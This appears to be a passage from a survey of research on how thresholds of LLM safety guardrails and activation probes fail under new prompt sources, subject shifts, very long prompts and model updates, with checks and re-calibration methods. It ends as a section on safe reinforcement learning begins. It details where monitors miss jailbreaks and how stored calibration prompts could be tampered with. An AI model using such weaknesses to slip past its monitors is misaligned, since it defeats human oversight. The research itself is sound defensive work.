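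Training a guardrail on more policies doesn't necessarily help it with unfamiliar ones. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from the training set of PolicyGuardBench to a small guardrail's training data. The guardrail's score on that benchmark's test set rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two other benchmarks, ATBench and DynaBench, rose only slightly. *UniGuard* attributes the larger gain to the training and test policies covering the same area of safety.

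*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports a better result for a guardrail trained to judge whether a web agent's actions comply with a policy. The researchers split their data into five domains and held out each in turn. Accuracy was about 93% on the domains used for training and averaged 90.8% on the held-out domain. They argue that a guardrail relying on superficial patterns in the data would have lost much more accuracy. This is a fair argument that the guardrail doesn't rely on patterns peculiar to one domain, but all five domains belong to the same benchmark, so the test wouldn't detect reliance on a pattern they all share.

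## How often does a fixed threshold fail on new inputs?

A fixed threshold usually misses its target when the new benign prompts come from a different kind of source. In the broadest test so far, it produced too many false alarms in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model. Thresholds worked much better between similar sources, and a few guardrails also handled large changes.

All the studies in this section set a threshold on one kind of data and tested it unchanged on another. When the threshold and the classifier are fixed, new benign prompts can change only the FPR, and new harmful prompts can change only the TPR. A company can therefore get as many false alarms as it expected and still miss far more harmful prompts.

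### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set each of five detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of benign prompts. The detectors were MTK, a linear probe, the crude detector of improbable text from the earlier comparison, GradSafe and HiddenDetect. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces in the model with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and HiddenDetect checks the model's activations for signs of refusal. They ran each detector on four language models and measured the realised FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed into a chatbot.

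| Detector (target FPR 5%) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Improbable text | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the twenty rates are above the 5% target, and fifteen are at least double it, which counts as failing closed. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations also exceeded the target. The exception both times was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of the WildChat prompts and so failed open.

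Some of the excess could be luck. With 200 calibration prompts, a 5% threshold sits at about the eleventh-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can move it. The true FPR has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, by the Beta formula for ranked samples. Measuring the rate on only 500 new prompts adds an error of about one point, for a combined standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Even if the new prompts came from the same source as the old ones, chance alone could produce a measured rate of up to about 9%, with 95% confidence. Sixteen of the twenty rates in the table are higher than that, and Tehabsim and colleagues report that most cases remain too high after a correction for multiple comparisons.

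To check whether a larger calibration set would have solved the problem, they also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set. The FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. The false alarms also did not come from a few real users attempting jailbreaks, since removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little.

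For two of the detectors, part of the cause is a form of overfitting. MTK uses 800 benign examples as references, the linear probe trained on the same 800, and 300 of them came from Dolly. The researchers calibrated on different Dolly prompts, but prompts from a familiar source still scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. This can't be the whole cause, because the detector of improbable text uses no reference examples and also exceeded its target on all four models.

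The twenty results all test the same change, from Dolly to real users' messages, so they are not independent failures. A different curated collection might have produced a smaller gap. Thresholds transferred better, though not exactly, between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. A company with no traffic of its own would therefore probably do better to calibrate on messages from another chatbot's users than on curated instructions.

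### What the right threshold costs

Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on separate ones. The false alarm rate returned to roughly the intended level, but detection fell. The table shows the linear probe's results, with the TPR averaged over twelve jailbreak families.

| Model | FPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
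|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

To catch 95% of jailbreaks, the probe on Llama-2 had to flag a fifth of real users' benign prompts, well above the 5% FPR target. A test on Dolly would not have revealed this. The same threshold correction cut GradSafe's TPR on Mistral from 75% to 35%. It raised HiddenDetect's TPR on Mistral from 4% to 9%, because the old threshold had been too strict. With thresholds set on ToxicChat for a 1% FPR, none of the four detectors that use a model's internals caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average.

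Some near-total failures don't show in the averages. On Llama-2, MTK detected only 11.4% of jailbreaks in the SAA family at the ToxicChat threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.942. It detects all of them once the threshold is loose enough to give a 7.6% FPR on ToxicChat. The Dolly threshold is looser still, with a 23.6% FPR on ToxicChat, so an evaluation on curated prompts would have shown complete detection at a nominal 5% FPR.

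### Harmless prompts on risky subjects

A guardrail's FPR can also hold steady on ordinary prompts but rise on prompts about one subject. Shire and Kim tested their three *PIDS-Bench* detectors on the 872 security-related benign prompts from public collections, using frozen thresholds that had been tuned for F1 without a target FPR.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary test prompts | FPR, security-related prompts |
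|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | about 1% | 33% |
| DistilBERT | about 2.5% | 47% |
| Word counts | about 5% | 45% |

All three detectors flagged far more benign prompts than before. Two of them, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, are small language models fine-tuned as classifiers, and the third weighs words and word pairs. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT five times each and searched every threshold for one that gave a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 10% on these prompts with an F1 of at least 0.95. None of the ten trained detectors had such a threshold. The lowest FPR that DeBERTa could reach while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above was 23% on average.

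Shire and Kim also tried to correct the fault by adding 419 benign prompts with security-related language to the training data. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on 600 test prompts that they had written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A team that tested only on its own prompts would have concluded that it had solved the problem. Adding more training prompts of the same kind did not help either, since the FPR did not fall steadily as their number rose from 100 to 419.

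Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a similar divide in probes on four language models. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, 450 prompts in which benign and harmful requests share the same alarming words. The threshold was not tuned on any data but left at the default, a 50% probability of harm. The probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding benign prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. Training on benign prompts with alarming words evidently wasn't enough to make the probes reliable on new prompts of that sort.

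A company's FPR could therefore rise without any change in its guardrail if more of its users began to ask about security. For example, if the FPR is 1% on ordinary prompts and 33% on security questions, and the share of security questions among benign prompts rises from 1% to 10%, the overall FPR rises from 1.3% to 4.2%.

### When the harmful prompts change

Shire and Kim's tests on specialised subjects separate the two kinds of failure. For each of four fields, they collected 250 benign texts and generated 250 attacks in the field's vocabulary. They used a threshold of 0.5 throughout instead of the tuned thresholds, which makes almost no difference for the word-count detector because its tuned threshold was 0.518.

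| Field | DistilBERT, FPR | DistilBERT, TPR | Word counts, FPR | Word counts, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

The threshold worked well in medicine and finance. In law, both detectors caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged a quarter of the benign texts, and DistilBERT's false-positive rate varied widely between training runs. In code, DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks, while its false-positive rate barely rose.

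Tsatsos also tested a threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. On the four models, it caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench because those prompts received lower scores.

Part of that gap is probably ordinary overfitting. The probes trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a linear classifier with thousands of input features can separate so few examples almost perfectly, giving the harmful ones very high scores. Tsatsos appears to have set the threshold on those inflated scores. At the default threshold of zero, the probes caught 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, so the threshold that caught far fewer must have been well above zero. On XSTest prompts held out of training, the probes had AUROCs of about 0.9, and at that level a threshold that catches 90% of harmful prompts would normally lie below zero. If the threshold was set on inflated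 scores, the new prompts alone would reduce detection by less than the experiment shows.

Even when the FPR stays close to its target, the harmful prompts that get through may be the ones that matter most. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) studied a harmfulness score computed from a model's attention patterns. Thresholds set for FPRs of 5% and 10% produced actual rates of 5.7% and 11.1%. Of the 100 harmful jailbreak requests the paper then used, 27 led the Llama model to give a harmful answer.

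| Target FPR | Realised FPR | Successful jailbreaks blocked | Failed jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 4 of 27 | 31 of 73 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 8 of 27 | 59 of 73 |

At the 5% target, the filter caught 35% of all 100 requests (its TPR) but only 15% of those that would have succeeded. Jailbreaks that worked on the model also tended to receive lower scores than those that failed. There were few successes, and an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. A second judge counted only 14 successes, but the successful jailbreaks again tended to score lower. A company that measures TPR on every harmful prompt, including those the model would refuse, could therefore overestimate how much harm its guardrail prevents.

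### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds of their Gemini probes on short prompts, by weighted error and without a target FPR. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They made the benign prompts by adding whole code repositories to coding questions from the short test set. The harmful prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, with similar amounts of code added.

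Twelve of the probes in the main comparison were trained only on short prompts. Five of them flagged between 6.5% and 82% of the long benign prompts, compared with less than 2% of the short ones. Two others caught less than 13% of the long attacks. The other five kept a false positive rate below 2% and a true positive rate above 92%. The results depended mainly on how a probe combined the scores of individual tokens.

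| How the probe combines tokens | FPR, short | FPR, long | TPR, short | TPR, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 86% | 1% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90% | 12% |
| Highest single tokens (worst version) | 1.1% | 82.1% | 90% | 100% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 91% | 97% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes a harmful request, since 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 barely affect the result. Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution but gives a benign prompt many more chances to trigger an alarm. Suppose each benign token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum makes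 a single odd token less likely to trigger an alarm, while a harmful sentence still stands out.

With the best probes, a threshold can still work after a very large change in prompt length, even without long training examples. However, Kramár and colleagues developed the newer designs specifically to handle long prompts, so the success of those designs is weaker evidence about changes that nobody expected. Failures can also occur without a threshold. When the team simply asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge each prompt, its TPR fell from 89% on short attacks to 45% on long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash held steady, at 91% and 94%.

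### A bad threshold or a bad ranking?

When both benign and harmful prompts change, a single score such as F1 can't show whether a detector did worse on benign prompts, harmful prompts or both, or whether a new threshold would help. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared 16 detectors, some nearly identical. It set each threshold to maximise macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign prompts, on 149 validation prompts. Only 41 of these were benign, so a single benign prompt could change the measured false positive rate (FPR) by 2.4 percentage points.

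Akinrele and Gowda then applied the thresholds unchanged to three other datasets. The first combines harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the second combines prompt injections with benign prompts that contain suspicious words, and the third is a large public benchmark of prompt injections. Macro-F1 was lower than on the original test set in 46 of the 48 comparisons. For RoBERTa, another small language model trained as a classifier, macro-F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.75, 0.64 and 0.64. Both exceptions were for a simple word-count detector that had scored 0.60 on the original test set. It reached 0.81 on the second dataset, and they attribute this increase to distinctive wording in the attacks.

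The study doesn't report the realised FPR at the frozen thresholds, so the 46 falls can't be read as a count of thresholds that missed an FPR target. It does report TPRs at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, but those use thresholds set again on each test set. The share of harmful prompts also changed, from 73% in the original test to 50% in the others, which by itself affects macro-F1.

The results still suggest that some thresholds were badly placed. On the third dataset, RoBERTa ranked prompts better than a detector based on sentence meaning and a few written rules (AUROC 0.84 vs. 0.80), but had a lower macro-F1 at the frozen thresholds (0.64 vs. 0.73). A new threshold would not have restored RoBERTa's original score, because its ranking had also worsened, from an AUROC of 0.98 on the original test.

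Luo and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They froze their threshold at 0.5 and tested it on other versions of the original prompts and on WildJailbreak. They also chose a new threshold using a labelled fifth of each new dataset.

| Test prompts | AUROC | F1, frozen threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English, translated and back | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
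| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

The threshold still worked well on prompts translated back into English. In the other four cases, F1 fell by 0.19 to 0.37, and choosing a new threshold recovered at most about 0.1. Most of the loss therefore came from poorer ranking or a different share of harmful prompts.

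Some of the loss that a new threshold recovered was not due to the shift. The score was not a true probability, so 0.5 was a poor threshold even before the shift. Luo and colleagues corrected the score's scale using only data from the original source, and F1 on WildJailbreak rose to 0.667, close to the 0.678 that the best possible threshold would give. In this case, the company could have avoided most of the threshold error before it saw any new prompts.

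That correction is meant to improve F1. A threshold set from a false-alarm budget can fail in a different way. Luo and colleagues also set one using only benign prompts. It nearly matched the best achievable TPR on paraphrased and English prompts, but on WildJailbreak it caught only 3% of harmful prompts, while a threshold set with knowledge of the new data caught 25%. The new benign prompts apparently scored lower than the old ones, so the threshold was higher than the budget required.

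The detector Latent Guard also failed on WildJailbreak at its published threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, on every model tested, the share of harmful prompts the detector missed and the share of benign prompts it flagged added up to nearly 1. If it missed 40% of harmful prompts, for example, it caught the other 60% but also flagged about 60% of benign ones. A flag at that threshold therefore gives almost no information about whether a prompt is harmful.

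## Does a threshold survive an update to the model it reads?

A company can replace the model behind a guardrail while its users keep sending the same prompts. In a test of 16 public model updates, probe thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts often flagged several times as many after the update, and in one case almost none. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before, but other studies found that some updates also make the ranking worse.

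The problem mainly affects probes. A guardrail that reads only the text of a prompt gives the same score whichever model answers it.

### Why a probe depends on one model

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations that prompt $x$ produces at one layer, often about 4,000 numbers, $w$ is the list of the probe's weights and $b$ is a constant. Training fits $w$ to the activations of one model. Bakker and Louizos (2026) note in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that even two models of the same width may encode the same information along different axes, so a probe trained on one cannot be used directly on the other. An updated model usually starts from the old model's weights, so the old probe still gives meaningful scores. But the update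 changes the activations from $h(x)$ to $h'(x)$, which changes the score by $w \cdot (h'(x) - h(x))$.

Tsatsos explains that the probe's score therefore changes only when activations move along $w$, however far they move in other directions. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on two datasets and measured how far the average benign prompt moved. Ordinary instructions (the Alpaca dataset) moved it by 29 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of an activation, but almost none of this movement was along the probe's direction. Safety training (the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset) moved it by 51 units, about 2 of which were along that direction, towards the harmful side. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate (FPR) rose to 1.6 times its target after fine-tuning on Alpaca and to 21 times after fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF.

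Safety training may therefore cause an old probe to score benign prompts as more harmful, though Shire and Kim offer this as an interpretation and ran each fine-tune only once. Longer training did not increase the error, which for both datasets was largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400.

### Sixteen public updates

In their main test, Shire and Kim used updates that developers had released for open models of up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of 1,000 or 5,000 benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new model. They measured the FPR on other benign prompts from the same source. They tested two of the updates on both AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, for a total of 18 cases. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained five versions of each probe and redrew the calibration and test prompts 1,000 times.

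In ten of the 18 cases, the threshold failed closed (the FPR at least doubled), and in one it failed open (the FPR fell to half or less). In the other seven, the FPR stayed within those bounds. The table shows seven of the 18 cases.

| Update | New FPR ÷ old FPR | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
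| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

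(The first four rows and the last are failures. The first, second, fourth and fifth rows use AEGIS2.0 and the others WildGuardMix.)

In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A chatbot that receives 100,000 benign prompts a day would go from about 1,000 false alarms a day to about 15,000. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 redraws.) AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases, much as in the earlier example with normal scores.

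The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks caught, rose in all ten cases that failed closed. A company that tracked only TPR would think the update had improved its guardrail. In the one case that failed open, TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, although AUROC fell by only 0.004. One case is too few to estimate how common open failures are.

The count of ten depends partly on the cutoff, a twofold rise in FPR, which Shire and Kim chose after seeing the first results. In four of the ten cases, the FPR rose by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.4, and the range over the redraws included 2. The other six cases are well above the cutoff.

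With a 5% target, the threshold failed in six of the 18 cases, five closed and one open. But a looser target isn't necessarily safer. For the update from Llama-3-8B to its chat version on AEGIS2.0, the FPR rose by a factor of 2.4 at the 1% target and 1.8 at the 5% target, so only the first counts as a failure. Yet the first increase adds roughly 1,400 false alarms per 100,000 benign prompts, and the second adds about 3,900. Shire and Kim also tested whether the new FPR missed its target by more than the old model's FPR did through sampling error. In the study's first phase, it clearly did for two of the seven updates tested on AEGIS2.0 at a 1% target and for six at a 5% target.

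Tsatsos found a similar pattern with probes at their default threshold, applied to models that DeepSeek had distilled by training base models on reasoning text from a stronger model. On OR-Bench, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042, but the share of harmful-sounding benign prompts that the probes flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the distilled ones.

### Why the two phases can't be compared

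Shire and Kim ran their test in two phases. The threshold failed closed in eight of nine cases in the first phase, and it failed in three of nine in the second. Six of the seven updates in the first phase turned a base model into a chat model, while most of those in the second changed a model already trained to follow instructions. The difference in failures may not mean that the first kind of update is more dangerous.

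The phases differed in too many other ways to support that. In the first, every model received the raw prompt, and the probe averaged activations over all of it. In the second, the chat models received the prompt inside their usual chat template, and the probe averaged over the user's message only. The first phase relied mostly on AEGIS2.0 and the second entirely on WildGuardMix. Shire and Kim also chose the first set of updates without a written rule, but fixed a rule for the second set before scoring any of its test prompts.

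The template may be responsible for some failures. Only two updates failed closed in the second phase, and in both the text around the user's message changed along with the model. When Shire and Kim instead trained probes on the last position of the formatted prompt, neither update failed closed. The update from the Llama-3 chat model to the Llama-3.1 chat model went from more than doubling the FPR to just over halving it. Shire and Kim also chose the layer again for this test, so the position may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a company can't assume that an update will move every probe's FPR in the same direction.

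There is some evidence that later updates change the FPR less. Four updates in the second phase were late training steps on models that had already been fine-tuned, and the FPR stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. Shire and Kim cite an independent, concurrent study, with thresholds set for a 5% FPR, which also found that updates to an already fine-tuned model move the FPR less than updates to a base model.

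### A change in the mean and the spread

Most of the change in the FPR comes from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Shire and Kim call their account of this the two-moment model. It takes each benign prompt's old score and moves it to the new mean and spread:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = \mu_1 + \big(s(x) - \mu_0\big)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

$\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those after it. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. A benign prompt that used to score 1.9 then scores 0.5 + 1.9 × 1.3 = 2.97, above a threshold of 2.326. The predicted FPR is the fraction of rescaled scores above the threshold. The old scores need not follow a normal distribution, because rescaling keeps the shape of their distribution, including any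 unusual tail.

In the second phase, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, above the 80% target Shire and Kim had committed to in advance. But the FPR hardly moved in 41 of the 63 (65%), where predicting no change would have been right. In the 22 harder cases, the prediction was right for 17, and a simpler version that changes only the mean was right for 9, so the spread clearly matters as well as the shift in the mean.

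A company can use the model to explain a change after an update but not to forecast one, because the model predicts the false positive rate on a set of benign prompts from the new mean and spread measured on those same prompts.

### A check without new labels

A company can turn the same idea into a check, as long as it has kept the benign prompts that set its threshold. It runs them through the new model, measures the mean and spread of their scores, and estimates how much the FPR has changed:

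$$G = \frac{P\big(Z > (T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{P\big(Z > (T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

$T$ is the threshold and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5, and nobody has to label new prompts. Shire and Kim tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase, about two thirds of which were failures. They took the means and spreads from the calibration prompts and compared the warnings with the actual change in FPR on separate prompts.

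*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* uses a check on AUROC for comparison, with criteria from Duan (2026). The check warns if AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70, and it needs labelled harmful prompts as well as benign ones.

| Check | Failures flagged | Other cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated change in FPR ($G$) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
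| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC check missed nearly all the failures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, caught the most failures but also warned about almost half of the harmless updates. Counting how many stored prompts the guardrail now flags worked about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain. When prompts were scarce (200), though, Shire and Kim found that the estimate separated failures from other cases better than the count did.

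The 156 combinations come from only seven updates, read at many layers, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 separate updates. Performance also varied between updates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate missed about two-thirds of the failures, though there were few of them.

General measures of similarity between the old and new models are a poor guide to whether a threshold will survive an update. On one standard measure, where 1 means identical, the Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B base models scored at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false positive rate tripled.

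Any check on stored prompts can also miss a change that affects other prompts. Shire and Kim ran their probes on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which contain alarming words. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on ordinary benign prompts rose to only 1.2 times its old value, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the XSTest prompts. A company whose users often ask about sensitive subjects should store some prompts of that kind and count them separately.

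### Setting the threshold again

If the FPR has changed, the company can compute a new threshold from the new scores of the same stored prompts. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for the nine cases of the first phase. The average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine. The probe stayed the same, and no one needed to label anything.

These averages hide the sampling error that any single threshold set on 1,000 prompts carries. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of benign cases needed to estimate an FPR of $p$ to within a fraction $r$ of its value:

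$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2\,p}$$

For a 1% FPR, this means 6,400 cases for a margin of a quarter either way and 40,000 for a tenth.

Berlin, who works at Cisco AI Defense, goes further and proposes converting all of a detector's scores to a fixed scale at each release. On this scale, a score of 0.3 always means that 1% of benign cases score higher, and 0.5 means that 0.1% do. Software that uses the scores can then keep its thresholds when the detector changes. In a test on credit-card fraud, the threshold meant to give an FPR of 1% gave 1.02% on new cases. The test involved one detector calibrated once, so it shows that the conversion is accurate but doesn't cover a series of updates.

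The new threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not always the old level of detection. On AEGIS2.0, the guardrail caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the Mistral-7B update. After the update, it caught 79.1% with the frozen threshold and 35.1% with the new one. The apparent gain with the frozen threshold came entirely from flagging more prompts of every kind. On WildGuardMix, detection fell from 71.3% before the same update to 62.6% with the new threshold. In the other seven cases, it ended close to its old level or above it. Tehabsim and colleagues saw a similar but larger loss of detection when they corrected thresholds for real users' prompts.

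The company has to keep the text of the prompts, since it can't compute new scores from old ones. The prompts must come from the population for which it set the original target. The company must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can change them can change the threshold.

A developer can also reset the threshold using unlabelled live traffic, which includes some harmful prompts. One method measures the share of traffic that scored above the threshold before the update, then picks a new threshold that flags the same share afterwards. Shire and Kim found that this works if the share of harmful prompts stays at 1%. When that share rose to 5% between the two samples, the method set the threshold far too high. The FPR fell to less than a third of its target, and the guardrail caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

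### Does simulated drift resemble a real update?

A new threshold is useful only if the probe still ranks prompts well, and one study suggests that tiny changes to a model can destroy the ranking. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise toxic online comments from embeddings, lists of numbers in which a language model summarises a text. They added random noise to the embeddings instead of updating the language model. At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a company that monitored confidence might not notice the problem.

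Sahoo and colleagues describe this noise as a rotation of about 1 degree, but by their own formula it is much larger. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, and the total length of the noise is about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$$

The original embedding has a length of 1, so the noise turns it by about 31 degrees.

Real updates can move activations that far. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the activations for a given prompt pointed 16 to 38 degrees away from those in the base model, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.011. This is probably because a real update moves similar prompts in similar ways, which preserves much of the order of their scores, whereas random noise moves each prompt independently and scrambles that order.

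Another of the paper's results doesn't seem to fit its formulas. In one version of the experiment, Sahoo and colleagues add the same vector to every embedding. That should change every score by nearly the same amount and leave AUROC almost unchanged, yet they report a fall to about chance. The code may differ from the formulas. The researchers also acknowledge that real updates may cause a different kind of drift, and say they don't know how large it is. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often updates break a probe, although its warning about confidence is sound.

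### When the ranking does get worse

Duan tested real changes and found that some of them damage the ranking. The study covers two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for four purposes at six layers. Some of the changes were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others were LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The study tested 2,520 combinations, counting five versions of each probe.

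| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to trust, but the exact percentages for fine-tuning are less certain because they come from only eight training runs, three LoRA and one QLoRA for each of the two models. Layers and probe versions within one fine-tune tend to fail together, so they aren't independent tests.

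The purpose of the probe mattered almost as much. Across all the changes, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes that detect personal information, 36% of those that detect harmful requests, 21% of those that detect high-stakes requests and 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Some of the fine-tunes trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probes read.

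Small falls in AUROC could hide larger losses at a strict threshold. For the harmful-request probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the median TPR at a 1% FPR fell by 10 percentage points.

Shire and Kim found smaller falls in their own LoRA experiments, with a median of about 0.009. They can't explain the difference, since the models, data and tasks all differed. The choice of layer may explain part of it, because their median is for the layer where the probe worked best before the update, while Duan counts six layers equally. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw larger falls after the public updates, up to 0.106.

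The information the probe needs usually survives the update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair worked without labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 of the damaged cases tested, but Duan's standard is lenient. A repair counts if it recovers half of the lost AUROC or brings the AUROC above 0.70.

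Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the repair. They describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference prompts, and train the probe on these angles. To use the probe on a new model, one only has to run the reference prompts through that model once. After updates, these probes lost less AUROC than ordinary ones. They also worked on independently trained models, where they kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, although transfer failed for some models and tasks.

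Neither Duan's standard nor an AUROC comparison shows whether the old threshold still works. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting a map from new activations to old ones, each in 27 cases. AUROC stayed high throughout, but the FPR at the old threshold missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the first kind of map and in 13 with the second, which allows only rotations and reflections around the average activation.

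## Do safety constraints learned in one environment hold in another?

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents can build a safety limit into training. The agent then learns to avoid harm in the environment where it trains, usually a simulator, but may not do so elsewhere. In a 2026 study of simulated diabetes treatment, seven of eight standard methods met both safety criteria, on average, on the virtual patients used for training, but none of the seven met either criterion on new patients. Constraints did hold on a few physical robots, whose designers had allowed for errors in the simulator or given the agent a cautious policy to fall back on.

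### A limit on expected cost

A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, which rises when something bad happens. A delivery robot might receive a reward for each parcel it delivers and a cost of 1 for each collision.

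Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent must find the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward while its expected total cost stays at or below a limit $d$:

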